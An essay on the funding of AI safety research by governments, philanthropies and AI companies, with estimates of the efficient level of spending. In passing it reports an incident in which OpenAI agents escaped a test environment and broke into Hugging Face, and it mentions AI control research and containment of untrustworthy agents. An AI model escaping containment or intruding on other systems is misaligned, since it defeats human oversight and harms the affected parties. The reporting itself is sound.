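The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives asked for full funding. In July, the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed scientific research, 500 times CAISI's annual allocation (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

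The Trump administration has requested $28 million for the 2027 financial year, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), which gives a slightly higher current figure of $11 million. It is seeking this increase even though it wants to cut NIST as a whole from about $1.85 billion to $800 million, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, which is closer to industrial policy than to funding a global public good. In June 2026 a House committee also advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

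More money would not necessarily produce more open work. By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had already begun asking why in August. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. An unpublished test result may still make a model safer if the developer acts on it, but outside researchers and other governments learn nothing from it.

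The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, has far more money. Its budget was $8.75 billion in 2026, though the administration has requested only about $4 billion for 2027. AI safety receives a small and uncertain part of that budget. The clearest recent commitment is AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, the American military's research agency, and with help from CAISSI.

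DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme with an argument close to the economic theory. Military and intelligence agencies need unusually reliable and secure AI, but companies underfund the remaining problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA drew up the list of problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 agencies. The list covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack. One problem is finding out why an AI agent failed after a long series of actions when investigators cannot see inside the model. Another is building a secure enclosure for an agent that may not be trustworthy.

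DARPA at first expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first round, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million for 12 months' work, plus computing power. Only American universities and military academies can apply, and each can submit one proposal per round. A project's leader must be a citizen or permanent resident. A governing council chooses which teams will present in person and then selects the winners.

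The programme restricts who can apply much more than who can use the results. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, says that projects should use permissive open-source licences. A programme intended to strengthen American security could therefore produce tools that a Chinese developer can use for free. DARPA also hopes that companies will invest in the same research after seeing early results, in which case public money would attract private money instead of replacing it.

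DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the program's first request for information, while GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results so far. Proposals for a second round, again with awards of about $1.5 million, were due on 6 November 2026. Ten such awards would cost about $15 million (£11 million), roughly 40 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

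### Other countries

Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, but neither has published the amount it gave. CIFAR, the Canadian partner, also advertised the fund to researchers. When Canada launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, the government promised C$50 million over five years to cover the institute's research and running costs. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for a similar institute.

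The European Union relies more on regulation. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) credits the EU's AI Act with the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies. Such rules move part of the cost of testing from taxpayers to developers, but they do not require developers to share their methods with rivals. In 2025, the EU's AI Office also sought contractors to help it assess dangerous models, with a budget of about €9 million. Because these evaluations are for a regulator, much of the work may stay confidential.

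Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. The centre also works on privacy and other subjects, so only part of that money goes to AI safety. Singapore's most widely shared contribution is probably the Singapore Consensus, which gave researchers from rival countries a common list of priorities at little cost.

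Budgets in Japan and South Korea are harder to compare because each country placed its AI safety institute inside a larger public body. China presented its counterpart in 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes. They fund their AI safety work from their ordinary budgets, and outsiders cannot easily separate it from other AI research.

### Britain as a test case

The United States would pay the most if funding followed the size of a state's economy. The table compares the annual budgets of three testing bodies with national income, using rounded exchange rates and GDP figures.

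| | Annual budget | Per $100,000 of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million (about $80 million) | About $2 |
| Canada | C$10 million (about $7 million) | About 30 cents |
| United States | $10 million | About 3 cents |

Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States, and about 60 times as much relative to GDP. The planned increase to $28 million would raise the American figure to only about 9 cents.

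The comparison leaves out grants, but these are unlikely to reverse the result. To match Britain's rate, the American government would have to spend about $600 million a year. That equals 400 AI Forge awards, or about 7 percent of NSF's budget. Secret military research could narrow the gap, but it would not be open safety work.

The United States spends a much larger share of GDP than Britain on neglected-disease research, so it does not neglect public goods in general. The difference between the two countries in funding open AI safety work therefore needs an explanation specific to AI.

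The American contribution looks even smaller relative to the size of the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $105 billion by mid-2026, so CAISSI's budget is roughly $1 for every $10,000 of their revenue. Britain has no British-owned developer of this size. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

American officials might reasonably expect developers to pay for much of the research. But British officials can also use developers' published research without paying for it, so free riding cannot explain why the United States does so little compared with Britain. The United States, unlike Britain, can regulate most frontier developers directly. This may reduce its need to pay for safety research, though it has so far largely left the industry to police itself.

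Industrial policy explains part of Britain's spending. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a lack of trust was one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a remedy. The October 2026 package also included money for British AI companies and chip design. But a government that mainly wanted to help its own industry would not open its grants to the whole world, as Britain did with the Alignment Project. Industrial policy is a better explanation for AI Forge, which has American universities and project leaders.

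Prestige fits well as a motive for Britain's funding of the Alignment Project. A government that gave money quietly to someone else's fund would support the same research but get less credit. DSIT presented the first grants as strengthening Britain's position as a world leader in frontier AI research. techUK, a British technology trade association that had lobbied for more money for the institute, praised it in *Budget Bytes* (2026) as a source of international credibility and influence. In Cornes and Sandler's terms, prestige is a private return that goes only to the actor that does the work. It may be worth more to Britain than to the United States, which already has influence through its companies.

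Leadership can also attract contributions from others. Nvidia chose to make its large pledge of computing power in Britain, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. As with other credits, these may cost the companies much less than their face value.

Fear of harm from foreign models best explains the timing of the latest increase. A year earlier, the government had planned to hold the institute's budget flat. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the change to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Narayan also warned that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the incidents cannot explain why Britain started the Alignment Project, which began before them, in July 2025.

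Fear also leads governments to fund many things besides open research. techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn package, and the institute's £120 million was less than 30 percent of that. Most of the rest went to biosecurity and cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. These measures mainly protect people in Britain, whereas any country can use a published alignment method.

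Each of these motives would make Britain more willing to pay even if it had no special concern for other countries. Such concern may also play a part, but its size can't be inferred from the spending. Britain's example is evidence against the view behind hegemonic stability theory that only the most powerful state can lead, because Britain organised an international fund despite having a much smaller economy than that state and no dominant developer. However, the fund's £27 million was far easier to raise than the cost of an experiment on the largest models would be.

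## Philanthropy and its largest funder

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has disclosed more spending on outside AI safety work than any government or developer. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people to work on AI safety) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically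 that year.

Only part of this money pays for research. A training course, for example, may produce future researchers, but it supports open safety work only indirectly. According to Berger's letter, grants for technical safety work came to $46 million in 2024 (27 percent of the total) and $157 million in 2025 (45 percent).

### Resolution and Redwood Research

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution studies alignment through mathematical theory and experiments, and uses AI models for part of the theoretical work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

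Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the British-led Alignment Project, and Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Because an alignment method is a best-effort good, one strong laboratory may achieve more than the same money would in many small grants. But a single laboratory can also fail, and Resolution will spread that risk only slightly by passing on a small part of its base grant to other researchers.

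Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, works on AI control, which aims to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million for the next two years.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI then brought in outside investigators. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Redwood could respond quickly because donors had already paid for its expertise.

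Some of Coefficient's other grants have produced tools and data that anyone can use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Cybench, a benchmark for hacking ability created with a grant to Percy Liang at Stanford. Evaluators now use it to test advanced models before release. Coefficient also supports Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that companies have little commercial reason to collect. Epoch's latest grant is $68 million over three years.

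Such commitments can far exceed spending in the same year. The new grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total almost $300 million, or about 30 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, but the recipients will spend much of the grant money in later years.

### Shares of philanthropic funding

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimated in November 2026 how much 13 philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and would give in 2026. The table combines the four smallest.

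| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
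| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

Some money appears in more than one row. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and is one of the four smaller funders. Removing BlueDot's $11 million, and about $3 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund, would raise Coefficient's 2026 share by less than half a percentage point.

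Moskovitz also gives money outside Coefficient. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for pooling donors' money. Adding these sums to Coefficient's would bring the share to 56 percent. But Coefficient also directs other people's money. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

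Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient may be too high for AI safety alone, because it combines two Coefficient funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers its share for that year from 72 to 69 percent.

The 2026 estimates are less certain. Manifund took its $200 million estimate for Longview from recruitment material that Longview has since removed, and its $100 million estimate for Astralis from a job advertisement. Many of the funders also support policy work, and Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems. The total therefore roughly measures philanthropic support for the field, and only part of it goes to open safety work.

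The totals also leave out some donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million in grants in 2025, and Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new safety organisations. The totals do not count Nvidia's pledge of computing power, Mercor's grants, government budgets or unannounced gifts.

The largest omission is probably the developers' own research. Anthropic alone could be spending nearly as much on its own safety research as Coefficient commits to outside work, based on the earlier rough estimate plus salaries.

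### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has far more wealth than Coefficient's donors but has only begun to spend it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

The Foundation gave $7.6 million in 2024. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), this included $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, almost all to community groups.

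The OpenAI Foundation has since promised much more. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

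The Foundation's safety grants belong to a programme called "AI resilience", which also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

| | All programmes | AI resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no deadline; $1 billion for all causes in the year from March 2026 | No separate amount |
| Approved | $1 billion by December 2026 | More than $130 million in preparation in June 2026 |
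| Paid | Several hundred million dollars | Not disclosed |
| Recipients named | 163 community groups and some health-data projects | No list by November 2026 |

Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore a guess about a programme that has not published a list of its grants. The Foundation has been more open about other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 organisations that will share $50 million. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe some of the projects that will share more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*. They justify the grants by arguing that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for such data, which is equally true of much open safety research.

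The Foundation cannot spend its $167 billion like cash. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. The Foundation's resilience team is also small, with three publicly named members. These are good reasons for a slow start, but they do not explain why the Foundation has named the recipients of its community grants but not those of its safety grants.

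### Giving from Anthropic shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could create another group of large donors. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares.

None of this money has to go to AI safety. One founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children, and employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. Many employees also cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

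There is some reason to expect Anthropic employees who donate to be interested in safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes close links between the company's staff and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good and has long counted AI risk among them. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026. That is a small fraction of the company's staff.

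Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, or $37 billion, and 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year from them, as much as Manifund expects from all 13 funders in 2026.

Anthropic's public benefit subsidiary, which is to hold 5 percent of the company's shares, will have few legal obligations to spend or disclose. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that a non-profit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Anthropic has said that it will report on the subsidiary's activities and will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

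### Funding that depends on share prices

TNW warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' value. If their shares fell sharply, donors would have less money for testing their models, perhaps when testing mattered most. Such wealth can change quickly. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, a third of its value at the November listing.

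In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), the co-founder of Manifund asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cites a 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggests that a crash may be less of a problem than it seems, because safety funding would also be worth less if one happened.

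The reply is only partly convincing. A crash might delay more powerful models, but people would still use the existing ones. The size of the new fortunes is a better reason not to worry too much. After an 80 percent fall, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, or 12 times what Manifund expects all its listed funders to give in 2026. The greater danger is to organisations that hire staff expecting gifts that then shrink or arrive late. Multi-year grants like Epoch's offer some protection.

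Coefficient is less financially exposed to AI than the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI company. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures. It estimated the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million, though that has probably risen a great deal since. The value of any Meta shares they still hold also depends partly on AI.

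### Paying the reviewers

Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may also have a conflict of interest when they fund those companies' evaluators. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged such a conflict at METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without verifying it.

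Moskovitz replied that all the shares are in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Berger said the shares did not go to Coefficient itself. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though the companies let it use their models for free.

These replies answer the charge of personal profit better than the charge of institutional interest. If Anthropic's shares rise, the couple's charities will have more to give away. A reader of METR's reports on Anthropic has reason to want to know about this connection, although it does not show that anyone has softened a review. The Hugging Face investigation is different because it concerned OpenAI. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, but they do have an interest in its main competitor.

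Coefficient has tried to prevent similar conflicts. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity, and in October 2026 it announced that by default it would donate its shares in them to a malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) confirms this. Coefficient therefore will not normally profit from these companies, but the arrangement does not cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic.

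Berger defends philanthropy more broadly by arguing that it can act before governments do, and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. He told the news site Semafor that the British and American safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Public money would not be tied to AI shares, but governments have their own industrial and diplomatic interests in the results.

### One donor's priorities

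When one organisation supplies more than half of the money, its mistakes can leave a whole line of research short of funds. Coefficient Giving acknowledges this danger and says, as an example, that in 2024 it was slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. The Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such work independently.

Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Coefficient cites certain conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. Other donors can support these groups, but only if they know about the funding gap and agree that it matters.

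Coefficient's main answer is to encourage more funders. It advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, usually helping them choose their own grants rather than pooling their money. Its grantees also raise money elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of the research organisation FAR.AI, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the developers' AI Safety Fund. It does not break down the total by funder, so Coefficient may still have provided most of the money.

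Donors who all rely on Coefficient's advice may share its blind spots, so having more of them does not necessarily add independent judgment. Moskovitz's gift through the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds independent judgment without adding a donor, because a separate group of evaluators recommends the grants.

Coefficient has also given its grantmakers more freedom. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. Faster decisions can help a field that changes every few months, but they give colleagues less time to object.

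### Crowding out or drawing in

Manifund's figures show no sign that Coefficient's growth has crowded out other donors. The seven other funders with figures for both years gave $157 million in 2025 and expect to give $436 million in 2026, or $407 million without Moskovitz's $29 million. Their giving is growing slightly faster than Coefficient's.

This does not prove that Coefficient attracted the other money. Rapid progress in AI may have persuaded all the funders to give more, and rising share prices may have made some of their donors richer.

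A more direct mechanism comes from the grantees. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a policy group wants to keep Good Ventures' share just below half, each $1 million it raises elsewhere lets it accept almost $1 million from Good Ventures. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for the same purpose, and Jaan Tallinn has made a similar conditional pledge to Lightcone Commons.

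In these cases an outside gift increases the leading donor's contribution, the reverse of crowding out. The condition also prevents the leader from expanding such a group alone, however much it is willing to pay. Resolution currently has no such limit, so another donor's gift might replace some of Coefficient's money there.

Coefficient says the grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. If this is right, other donors are paying for valuable work that Good Ventures would not have funded. But the estimate is Coefficient's own and appears in an appeal for more donors.

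Some smaller funders have shrunk while Coefficient has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, paid out $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over certain kinds of grants, so crowding out by Coefficient may not fully explain the decline. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

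Coefficient is giving more now, partly because it expects large new donations from AI wealth and wants organisations to be large enough to use them. Hiring and planning take time, so money that arrives today can make later gifts more useful. In the simple model of separate funding, by contrast, a donor who expects others to give soon has a reason to wait.

### Wealth or values

Moskovitz and Tuna need a large fortune to commit $1 billion a year, but many richer people and institutions give much less to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has about eight times their combined personal and foundation wealth. If Manifund's estimates are right, Coefficient will commit about four times as much as the Foundation in 2026. That would be nearly 5 percent of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth, compared with 0.15 percent of the Foundation's, a rate roughly 30 times as high.

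The comparison somewhat overstates Coefficient's contribution, because its $1 billion includes other donors' money and grants for later years. The Foundation is also new to large-scale giving and holds shares that are hard to sell, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap. The cost to Coefficient is clearly disproportionate to its donors' resources.

Other rich people in technology have chosen different causes. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund disease research that uses AI, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donate computing power to scientists and universities. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave $14 million to a study of unconditional cash payments. At least on safety research, these donors resemble the rich actor with a weak preference in the earlier model.

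Moskovitz and Tuna's giving outside AI safety is also evidence of their values. The largest share of their donations so far has gone to global health, including malaria prevention, which mostly benefits people they will never meet. They have also said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune. Their interest in AI safety began about a decade ago with a $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, years before they invested in Anthropic, so a financial stake in that company cannot have been their original motive.

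Coefficient Giving's commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The couple's fortune and their concern for other people probably did not grow as much, so neither explains why their giving rose so quickly. Coefficient attributes much of the urgency to a belief that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and says it is finding more projects worth supporting. A donor's willingness to pay can therefore rise quickly when the danger seems closer and there is more useful work to fund.

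## How large the shortfall is

Measuring how far separate funding falls short of the efficient amount requires knowing how much the world spends now, how much a lower risk is worth, and how much risk another dollar removes. Outside spending is roughly known, and economists have standard ways to value a lower risk of death. Nobody has measured how much risk another dollar removes, so estimates of the shortfall depend heavily on assumptions about it.

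### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers the best-known estimate. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk of extinction, *x*. This person maximises

*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] · β*V*.

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption during a period of danger, δ is the chance of extinction at the end of that period, *V* is the value of the life that follows, and β discounts *V* because it lies in the future. The person is selfish, so *V* leaves out future generations.

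If society spends *m* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^*m*.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
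| Length of the period of danger | 10 years | 5–20 years |

American agencies use the $10 million figure when they set safety rules. The value of ξ is a guess. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the recommended amount falls to 5.9 percent. If the person also cares about one future generation, it rises to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the average is 8.1 percent. The best amount is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. It is zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the optimum at 1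 percent of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

### Counting the cost for all ten years

These percentages are too high for the inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. But Jones values removing a 1 percent risk entirely at only $100,000 per person, and the baseline spending removes a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000.

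The error is in the units. Jones puts ten years of spending into the risk formula but weighs the value of life, measured in years of consumption, against only one year's sacrifice. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when the cost covers all ten years and everything else stays the same.

| Case | Jones's answer (% of GDP a year) | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
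| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5 | about 5 |
| 5% risk | not given | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | not given | 15.8 |

In the corrected baseline, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit, so a selfish person would spend nothing. By a rough calculation, some spending would be justified in about 15 percent of the simulations, instead of 67 percent.

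A result from computer security supports the same conclusion. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. The limit also applies to Jones's formula. With a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, the expected loss is $50,000 a person. The best total spending is then at most about $18,400 a person, or roughly 2 percent of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the research is.

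Jones's large percentages would therefore need a risk of 5 to 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts that such surveys are reliable and lists overconfidence and the framing of the questions among the possible biases.

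### What another dollar achieves

Current spending may still be too low after the correction. Jones's formula extrapolates the effect of the first billion dollars from a guess about the effect of $31 trillion, a year of American GDP. In the baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in 3.4 million. Because funders in a small field can start with the most promising projects, the first ones could easily be three times as productive as the formula implies, which would be enough to justify the spending.

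Jones's simplest calculation does not depend on the effect of a full year's GDP. It assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The best total per person is then

0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000,

a figure that also appears in Lashkari's slides. For the whole country this is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years. That is about 0.1 percent of GDP, less than a hundredth of Jones's baseline answer, but still some 18 times what Manifund's listed philanthropic funders expect to give worldwide in 2026. So the same risk and the same value of life can imply either no spending or a large increase, depending on the assumed effect of the money.

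In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that safety research is much more effective than it is in Jones's baseline. One developer shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, and the customers lose services equal to about two months of normal supply. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. At Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue, two months of sales would be about $11 billion. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP reduces the risk by less. Gan's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

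The threshold also depends on who is paying. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that spending is over a thousand times too low. A commenter objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives, so a donor with that option would want $1 billion of safety spending to lower the risk to the world's eight billion people by one in 40,000. That is about 85 times the reduction that would satisfy the American government. A donor who cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

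### Other estimates and objections

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much consumption humanity should give up to eliminate the risk of extinction from AI. If there is a 1 percent chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and another 1 percent chance 50 years later, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. For a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the figure is 87.5 percent in their main example.

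They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal", but this does not follow from willingness to pay alone, because more spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. Their figures are also high because they assume that safe AI would make the economy grow by 5 to 40 percent a year, so extinction would mean losing an extremely rich future.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more public spending on catastrophic risks, without giving special weight to future generations. But governments do not seem to spend on that basis. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with the defence of Earth against asteroids. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to reduce the chance of a strike that would kill its population. The reduction was 12 in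 a million over ten years. This implies the government valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark.

Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. She also points to free riding, since the United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence, which protects everyone else too. Her comparison is better evidence of what governments are likely to pay than of what they ought to pay. An asteroid programme has a clear task, but Lashkari notes that what an investment in AI safety would buy is much less clear.

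### Comparison with capital spending

Advocates of more funding often compare safety budgets with what technology companies spend on data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and puts the 2026 total at $725 billion. The table compares this spending with Manifund's count of safety funding, which excludes government funding and the developers' own research.

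| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic funding for AI safety | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $725 billion |
| Capital spending per dollar of safety funding | about $720 | about $390 |

Safety funding has grown faster than capital spending but is still tiny beside it. That gap alone is not evidence of a shortfall, because data centres need land, power and hundreds of thousands of chips, while much safety research needs mainly people. A city can spend far more on building bridges than on inspecting them and still inspect them well enough. The efficient amount of safety funding depends on how much harm additional research would prevent, and capital spending is a poor guide to that.

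Capital spending is also a poor measure of investment in AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts the expected total for the largest American cloud companies at about $800 billion, but notes that some of this is unrelated to AI. The figure also omits private companies and firms outside the United States. In February, Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) had put the year's spending at $690 billion. If safety funding had stayed the same between the two estimates, its ratio to capital spending would have fallen by about 14 percent, although no safety project had become more or less useful.

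One percent of the four companies' capital spending in 2026 would be about four times the philanthropic total, which suggests that the industry could afford to fund much more safety research. The spending also suggests that the danger may be growing, since more computing power lets developers train stronger models. But the comparison doesn't measure the value of another safety project, which has to be estimated separately.

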